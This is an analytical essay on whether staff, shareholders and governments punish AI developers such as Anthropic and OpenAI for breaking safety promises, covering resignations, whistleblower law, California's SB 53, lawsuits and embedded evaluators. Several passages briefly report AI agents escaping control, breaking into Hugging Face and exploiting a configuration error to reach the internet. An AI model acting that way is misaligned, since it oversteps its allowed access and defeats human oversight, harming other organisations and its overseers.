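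New shareholders can't force Anthropic to speed up or to keep a safeguard, because its seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. But they can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the founders' wealth.

The founders have a personal financial reason to care about some broken promises, because they and the other large shareholders have agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year. A breach discovered in that time would reduce the value of shares they could not yet sell, but if it stayed hidden for longer, they could sell before anyone found out.

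## Do employees punish a broken promise?

Since 2024, engineers at AI developers have responded more to danger than to broken safety promises. In theory, they are the people best placed to hold a developer to its promises, because they can see how thoroughly it tested a model, they are hard to replace, and some took the job because they wanted AI to be safe. Customers can't see the testing, and many wouldn't care about it. However, many engineers also own shares in the company, which gives them a financial reason not to punish it.

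### What employees can do that customers can't

If a developer skips a promised test, the people who were going to run it will almost certainly know. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team knew about their shortage of computing power long before the public did. In the trust game, an audience that learns of a breach after one release instead of four can deter developers who are much less patient from breaking a promise.

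Employees can also impose a real loss by leaving. Suppose 1,000 researchers each accept $1 million a year less than a competitor would pay them because they believe a developer's promises. This saves the developer $1 billion a year, which is worth $10 billion today at a 10% annual discount rate. At its offer price, Anthropic would lose about as much by delaying all its profits for three and a half weeks. Keeping these researchers could justify a short delay, but not the years of delay that Anthropic's old pause pledge might have required.

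The loss is larger in a race, because researchers who resign may join a competitor. Unlike customers, who can only take their business elsewhere, researchers can erase the lead that the developer broke its promise to get. In the race for a prize of 100, cutting a safeguard raised the developer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If resignations then lowered that chance by 5 points, the gain from cutting the safeguard would fall from 6 to 1.

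Finally, employees may respond to a breach that harms only other people. A researcher who joined a company to prevent engineered pandemics loses part of the reason for the job if the company drops its safeguards against biological weapons. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, but he has an interest in saying so. There is little independent evidence on hiring. LinkedIn listed 5,567 Anthropic employees in July 2026, five months after the company withdrew its pause pledge, according to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company still had many employees after the withdrawal, but a headcount doesn't show who left or who turned down an offer.

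### Shares and divided loyalty

In the trust game, the audience loses nothing by withdrawing its trust from a developer that breaks its promises. But an employee who quits over a broken promise often loses money, because part of her pay is in shares that vest over time and she forfeits the unvested shares when she leaves.

Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested shares, and her employer raises its value by 1% by dropping a safeguard. She gains $20,000 if she stays and loses the $2 million if she resigns. If a competitor offers her $1.8 million in its own shares, moving leaves her $220,000 worse off than staying. But she would need to trust that competitor's promises more, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened theirs. An engineer who objects strongly enough may have to leave the industry and lose the full $2 million.

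An employee who owns shares in the company is not a short-run player, because she shares in its later profits. She has good reason to object in private to a breach that might cause a scandal, but objecting in public may lower the value of her shares.

OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. According to Lawfare, the board did not trust him to share safety-relevant information candidly. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. At the time, employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many may have acted out of loyalty, or because the board explained itself badly, but they were threatening the board that was supposed to hold the chief executive to the company's mission.

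### The departures and exit agreements of 2024

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in the months around the end of the Superalignment team. According to a Fortune article from May 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders left before Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and the company had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking. In a later Fortune (2024) article, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August.

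The departures of Leike and Kokotajlo are the clearest case of employees leaving after a company broke a specific promise, but the broken promise was only one of their reasons. Leike complained about computing power, while Kokotajlo said more generally that he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle human-level AI responsibly.

The departures did not get OpenAI to keep its promise, and it disbanded the team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in September 2024 the company announced a new group to promote its mission, but later disbanded that group too and moved its seven members elsewhere.

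OpenAI gave way much faster over its exit agreements. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox described terms that barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. According to the passage Willison (2024) quotes, employees violated the agreement if they even admitted it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested shares. Some people had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), six days after the Vox article OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

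The computing pledge was supposed to protect everyone, but the exit terms threatened the savings of OpenAI's own staff. False accounts differ from pollution in a similar way, because they harm people the company depends on. OpenAI also had little to lose by giving up the terms if it had never used them, as Altman claimed in a statement that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces.

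While the terms were in force, outsiders could learn almost nothing from a former employee's silence. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company broke a promise, and that only one in ten former employees who knew of a breach would mention it. If a former employee who would have known says nothing, your estimate falls to 47%.

Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he believed he would lose shares worth at least 85% of his family's net worth, The Decoder reports. His criticism was more credible because he expected to give up so much to be free to make it. He still couldn't say everything he knew, because he had signed a separate confidentiality agreement when he joined.

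In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. The signatories asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. Their allegations were modest. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggests that confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the signatories knew of anything worse that they couldn't discuss.

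### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, far more people signed a letter that was much safer to sign. In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatories. The total later reached 1,386, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026).

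About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz quotes these rough figures, which are based on LinkedIn headcounts. Anthropic's staff may be more worried than the others, or they may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had signed.

The letter was hardly a punishment, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it and both companies endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories accused no company of breaking a promise and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, so almost a quarter of them felt that signing was risky even though their employers supported the request.

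The signatories also accepted the argument that Anthropic had used in February to justify withdrawing its pause pledge, writing that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Someone who believes this has little reason to punish an employer for refusing to pause alone, and may prefer to ask the government to make all the companies slow down together. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, but only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which is enough to explain the pauses even if the letter had no effect.

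Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist American military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The employees were defending specific limits, so staff can organise around a rule when they know what it forbids. OpenAI still reached an agreement with the Pentagon, but said the agreement contained similar limits.

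### A resignation and an anonymous warning

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He had little to gain financially from criticising the two companies, which made him easier to believe.

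The researcher who quit did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade, and his admission that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger stayed at the company, which he thought was trying its best.

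Outsiders can learn a lot from a resignation like Coxon's about what insiders fear, but little about whether the company keeps its promises. Suppose a researcher who fears extinction has a 10% chance of quitting in a given year if the company keeps its promises and a 12% chance if it breaks them. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, so an outsider who put the chance of a breach at 50% would raise it to about 55% after a resignation.

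Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier four days after the announcement, and Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators. The company could well have been preparing both before Coxon left. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but one of its internal systems had just exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

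In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to stop training new models altogether, and researchers with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits first. Both companies had promised at Seoul not to release a model whose risks they couldn't bring below their own thresholds. The employees feared future releases of dangerous models, so there was no breach to report yet.

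Neither company announced in response that it would stop releasing its models. Both told Mills about steps they had already taken. Anthropic cited delays in pretraining a recent model, and OpenAI cited new safety requirements. According to Infobae, on 18 November, six days before Mills's report, OpenAI publicly described holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

Employees may have had more influence through internal objections than through public protest. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns, which is the best sign in this record that staff changed a developer's behavior. The researchers did not resign or publish a letter, so outsiders who count resignations will miss this kind of pressure.

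Some people at the companies want to reserve the strongest models for internal use. Customers then couldn't examine these models and might have no system card to read, so almost no one but employees could tell whether the company was keeping its promises about those models. The Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Who is left to object?

Resignations can make it easier for a company to break its next promise. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would publicly oppose a broken promise, and managers would back down if at least 20 did. The company breaks a promise secretly, and 15 of the 30 find out and leave. If the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, only 15 objectors remain, too few to stop managers from breaking the next promise openly.

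Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI lost nearly half of its long-term-risk staff within months. The company's workforce can also change without anyone resigning, because people who care about its promises may stop applying.

Competitors may hire the employees a company loses in this way. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he signed the 2026 letter. John Schulman, who took over Leike's work at OpenAI, later became chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines and also signed the letter. Their departures probably left OpenAI with fewer senior people willing to object, but they gave its competitors more. Competitors gain no one when a researcher leaves the industry, as Coxon did.

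### Protecting whistleblowers

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objected that many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated, so an engineer who revealed a broken voluntary promise might have had no protection.

California's Senate Bill 53 has partly closed this gap since January 2026. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an employee can now report a breach as a violation of the law. The company may not retaliate against her or use a contract to stop her. She may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and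 send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

The law's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects their reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act, but not disclosures to a newspaper. Customers and job applicants may therefore not learn of a report unless the state acts publicly. The duty to follow a framework would also not cover a promise made only in a blog post, such as OpenAI's computing pledge.

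Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report that a company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company broke no law. It would also stop employers from using employment contracts to waive these rights.

Modest whistleblower protection could make a breach much harder to hide. If ten employees know about a breach and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If protection raises each person's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one report rises to 89%. The company could respond by telling fewer people. If only three know, the chance falls to 49%, although a developer would struggle to limit knowledge of something like a missing safety test to three people.

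### Broken promises or danger?

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge is the best test of whether employees punish a developer for breaking a promise, because everyone at the company could read the old and new texts. No public wave of resignations followed. Coxon joined around May 2026, more than two months after the withdrawal, and when he left he objected to the race itself. The employees who spoke to Mills in November were also worried about what the models could do.

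Promises still seem to influence staff before they come due, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic's original policy did. Engineers who wanted stronger safeguards could point to a public goal, and managers had a reason to assign them staff. But employees may also accept a revised promise if they think the old one no longer makes sense, and the signatories' view of competition suggests many thought this.

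Employees mostly respond to danger, so a developer can lose them even if it keeps every promise. It can also retain them after withdrawing a promise if they believe it is still more careful than its competitors. Employees therefore give a developer a reason to be cautious with a model that frightens them, but a much weaker reason to keep a promise they now consider pointless.

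## Do governments punish a broken promise?

Governments have seldom acted against AI developers for breaking a safety promise, and have mostly acted after something went wrong. They can harm a developer more than its customers or staff can, because they can demand its internal documents, fine it and pass stricter laws. Developers make voluntary safety commitments partly to persuade governments that stricter laws are unnecessary.

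### Promising in order to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this bargain for companies that pollute. In the model, consumers need time and money to get a law passed, so companies can prevent one by cutting pollution just enough that consumers no longer find the law worth the effort.

The threat of legislation gives developers a reason to provide safeguards only if it is believable. Suppose a law would give the public safeguards worth 10, and campaigning for it would cost 4. If developers already provide safeguards worth 6, the law would add only 4, so nobody gains by campaigning. Developers will therefore provide 6 and no more. If campaigning would cost 12, nobody would campaign even if developers provided no safeguards, so developers have no reason to provide any.

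Maxwell and his co-authors found some evidence for this in records of toxic chemical releases. Companies cut their releases when membership of conservation groups grew, which the economists took as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. But places with more conservationists may also have more customers and employees who object to pollution, so the threat of a law may not explain the whole reduction. Lyon notes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that reducing pollution sometimes saves money, which is another possible motive. Similarly, an AI developer may keep its agents under control because its customers want that anyway.

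Companies may be able to reduce support for regulation by promising fairly little. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. AI developers made their White House and Seoul commitments in large groups, so those commitments may have reduced demand for a law even though they contained no penalties.

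A new law is also a poorly aimed punishment, because it burdens every developer. Suppose there are six developers, a strict law would cost each of them 10, and a breach by one raises the chance of the law by 20 percentage points. The breach adds 12 to the industry's expected costs, but only 2 of that falls on the developer that broke its promise. That developer doesn't fall behind its competitors either, since they have to obey the same law.

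Some developers say they want a law. Amodei has proposed one that would slow the whole industry, and Altman called for federal regulation in September 2026. A company that wants to be more careful, but fears losing ground if it is careful alone, might welcome a law, so the threat of one may not deter it from breaking its commitments.

### Will anyone check?

Unlike a short-run player, a government has to live with the developer's later behaviour, so the theory's guarantees about short-run audiences only partly apply to it. A government also has its own aims. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Depending this heavily on two companies gives the state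 a reason to overlook what they do.

But a government can also build a reputation. Just as the chain store fought its first few competitors to deter the rest, an attorney general might sue one developer, even if the case costs more than it recovers, so that the others take the next warning seriously.

A regulator may also lack a reason to look for breaches. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study a proposal in which AI companies must hire private regulators licensed by the government. In their main example, a regulator can spend 1 on good tools and staff, which lets it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or spend nothing and catch no one. The companies see what the regulator has done before they decide how safely to work. If they work safely only when the regulator has invested, its profit depends on how the government pays it:

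| The government pays the regulator 1.2 | Profit if it invests | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| For catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless it misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the first scheme, a regulator that invests scares the companies into working safely, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to working unsafely. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a regulator that catches nobody doesn't collect it. The second scheme pays the regulator for deterring unsafe work, so investing is worthwhile as long as the payment is greater than 1. Even then, not every regulator in the simulations invests, and the government needs its own way to find out what the regulators missed.

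The model covers only private regulators, but an attorney general may face a similar problem. Voters notice a lawsuit after a break-in, but few would hear about an inspection that prevented one.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has turned some voluntary promises into legal duties by requiring large developers to "comply with" the frameworks they publish (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), a developer is large if it and its affiliates have annual revenues above $500 million, and the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

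The legislature had passed a broader bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the technology industry successfully lobbied to weaken it further. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which helped draft the bill, alleged that OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt companies that work with the federal government on evaluating AI. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replies in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* that the company did not oppose the bill and only commented on making it consistent with other standards. A developer worried about legislation may find it easier to lobby than to keep its promises.

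The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the state caught every violation, the fine alone would deter only those that saved a developer less than $1 million. That might include publishing a document late, but not breaking the law to avoid delaying a model.

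A court ruling could hurt a developer more than the fine, because it would be much stronger evidence of a breach than an accusation. A business customer might think there is a 20% chance that a developer has broken its framework. If a watchdog is three times as likely to accuse a developer that broke its framework as one that didn't, an accusation raises the customer's estimate to 43%. If a court is fifty times as likely to rule against a developer that broke its framework, a ruling raises it to 93%. The ruling affects the customer's decisions only if the customer cares about the breach, but it makes the breach hard to dismiss as a disagreement about wording.

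### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, called the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, the company says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model gets a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and the tier determines the precautions OpenAI must take.

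In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times. The company had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of their system cards mentioned the tiers. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, described how little the law demands: "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

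OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the new document explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements. This may be a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, since OpenAI had already put Astra in the highest category of the older framework. The answer is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project.

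This accusation is much easier to check than the group's earlier one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can search a system card for a tier. But OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them. In that case, it broke its framework only if it had also promised to publish the assessments, as the Midas Project says it had.

California has taken no publicly known position on the missing tiers. At the end of September the state served OpenAI with a subpoena about the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. The office sued OpenAI in November, but the complaint's title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

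### One document for the law and another for the public

A company that is legally required to follow its own safety framework is less likely to be punished if the framework requires very little. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk without binding the company to precautions for each tier. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher argues that Anthropic designed the legal document to be easy to comply with, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it.

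Anthropic often revises its voluntary policy and may not want to be sued over each version, which would be a more innocent explanation than Gallagher's. Either way, the promises that outsiders would most like the state to enforce are in the document that SB 53 may not cover.

OpenAI's two documents differ in the opposite direction on at least one point, since its legal framework covers loss of control and its voluntary one apparently doesn't. OpenAI therefore exposed itself to an accusation it could have avoided by promising less, which other developers' lawyers have presumably noticed.

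New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's Code of Practice places similar duties on companies that sign it. Gallagher complains that these rules, like California's, leave companies to verify their own compliance. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

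### Misleading statements

American law prohibited businesses from deceiving customers long before AI laws existed. The Federal Trade Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their decision. States have similar laws. California's covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice.

A developer may break a promise without deceiving anyone if it sincerely promised a safeguard and later announces that it is dropping it. But it makes a false claim if it keeps advertising the safeguard after removing it. It may also be hard to show that a promise to protect other people affected customers' decisions.

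The lawsuit that the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 tests how far these laws reach. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI instead missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies.

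California's second claim, public nuisance, doesn't depend on a broken promise. A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer. If a court agrees, developers that never promised anything could also be liable. Nuisance law would then give developers a reason to work safely, whereas deception law mainly gives them a reason to describe their safety practices accurately or say less about them.

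California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The size of the fines depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. If a million people had read a misleading statement and the court counted each reader as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

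OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed them.

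Outsiders have already learned something from the investigation, since the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's answers to the state. No customer or job applicant could have made the company answer. But the attorney general complains that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A developer will give a government as little as it can if it expects the full record to hurt it more than appearing uncooperative would.

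In August a group of state attorneys general also demanded answers about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Such investigations can end without a finding of wrongdoing.

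Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case is about ChatGPT's own users. The state accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing the product to the public, including children, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to people who used the chatbot.

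California's case differs because most of the people it seeks to protect never bought anything from OpenAI. Customers and investors have little reason to punish a developer for endangering such people, so governments may be the only audience with both the reason and the power to do so. But California began its formal investigation after agents broke into another company. The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, made five months before the break-in, concerned safeguards against this kind of behaviour.

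Four nonprofit groups have used the same unfair-competition law against five AI developers at once. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. A developer gains less from being more careful than its competitors if it is sued along with them anyway.

### The White House accord

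On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, like the commitments of 2023. Officials and company representatives met on 3 December to set dates, which CNA (2026) reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Who the auditor is, if the company says |
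| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls against models getting into systems in unexpected ways | Whether the announcement appeared |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

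The dates improve on the 2023 commitments because a missed deadline is easy to notice. But a company could meet all four with weak standards and an undemanding auditor. The company chooses and pays that auditor, who may not want to lose a client. The wording on the board committee is even looser, since a company that tried and failed to arrange a meeting would still have kept its word.

The accord also shows how the bargain over legislation can fail. The law firm WilmerHale, in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), describes the federal approach as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. In March the White House had recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. A developer that breaks the accord therefore has little reason to expect a strict federal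 law in response. The threat of legislation comes mainly from the states, and if Congress followed the March recommendations, developers would have much less to gain by restraining themselves.

### Punishment for keeping a limit

A government can also punish a developer for refusing to drop a limit on how its AI is used. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That label is normally meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. The dispute was still unresolved in October.

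The trust game shows what such a penalty does to the incentive. Suppose the government takes x from the developer's payoff in each release for which it keeps a promise, and stops once the developer gives in. Keeping the promise then earns 2 − x per release. Breaking it still earns 3 once and 1 afterward, so the developer keeps its promise only if

δ ≥ (1 + x) / 2.

The required discount factor is 0.5 without a penalty, 0.75 with a penalty of 0.5, and 0.95 with a penalty of 0.9. If the penalty is 1 or more, an ordinary developer gives in no matter how patient it is, because the government takes away everything the developer gained from being trusted.

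The same penalty makes a refusal more informative, since few ordinary developers would refuse when threatened with it. Anthropic's refusal was therefore much better evidence of its character than years of publishing system cards on time. The consumers who switched to Claude in protest may also have offset part of what the company lost with the government.

But the refusal was evidence about only one kind of promise. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge at about the same time, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the company would keep any promise regardless of the consequences. If OpenAI is right that its own agreement with the Pentagon contains similar limits, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits themselves than to how Anthropic proposed to apply them.

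Other developers can learn from the episode without being in a dispute themselves. A company that expects the government to object to a limit can leave it out of its published policy, and outsiders will never know the company considered it.

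## What would make reputation a stronger incentive?

An ordinary developer keeps a promise when the trust it would later lose by breaking the promise is worth at least as much as the immediate gain. A remedy therefore has to make breaches easier to recognise, increase what the developer loses from them, or reduce what it gives up by keeping its promises.

### Sharper promises

A promise with a date and a stated test of completion raises the likelihood ratio, because a developer that kept the promise can prove it and one that broke it has less room to claim otherwise. In the trust game with noisy reports, raising the ratio from 2 to 5 increases an honest developer's best average payoff from 1 to 1.75 per release. Raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.14, so the vaguest promises are most worth rewriting.

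The White House accord's deadlines for December and January are an improvement of this kind. The "Paris call for AI safety and security", which ten AI companies joined in November 2026, is much vaguer. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, agreed to permit some independent testing and to shut down their systems when things go awry. An outsider could hardly tell how little testing would break this promise, or how badly things must go before a company has to shut down a system.

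The main objection is that developers will promise less if others can hold them to their promises. Suppose a company would make either a vague promise about ten safeguards or a precise one about four. If the vague promise is too loose to deter any breach, the public is better off with the precise one. But a vague promise can still help inside a company. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's original policy did so by giving staff a public goal to work toward. A company can keep that benefit by publishing a short list of firm promises and a longer list of goals. Anthropic already separates the two, although its firm promises are now rather weak.

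### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised "employee-like access" to outside evaluators, who would work inside the company and see roughly what its staff see. These evaluators could improve the signal by checking things that no system card shows, such as a team's share of the chips. They could also reveal breaches sooner. The press reported the Superalignment team's missing chips after ten months. If an evaluator had reported them after one quarter, the discount factor needed to deter the breach in the trust game would have been 0.5 per quarter instead of 0.84.

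Anthropic and OpenAI soon disagreed with the evaluators about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

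On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them publicly.

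These terms are much better than those METR had in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed then that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limit |
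|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the risks from its models | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with restrictions on interviewing staff |
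| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of its tests for misaligned behaviour | Six weeks, and no publishing about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. He also notes that none of their four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators may therefore learn a lot about OpenAI's models but very little about whether the company keeps its commitments.

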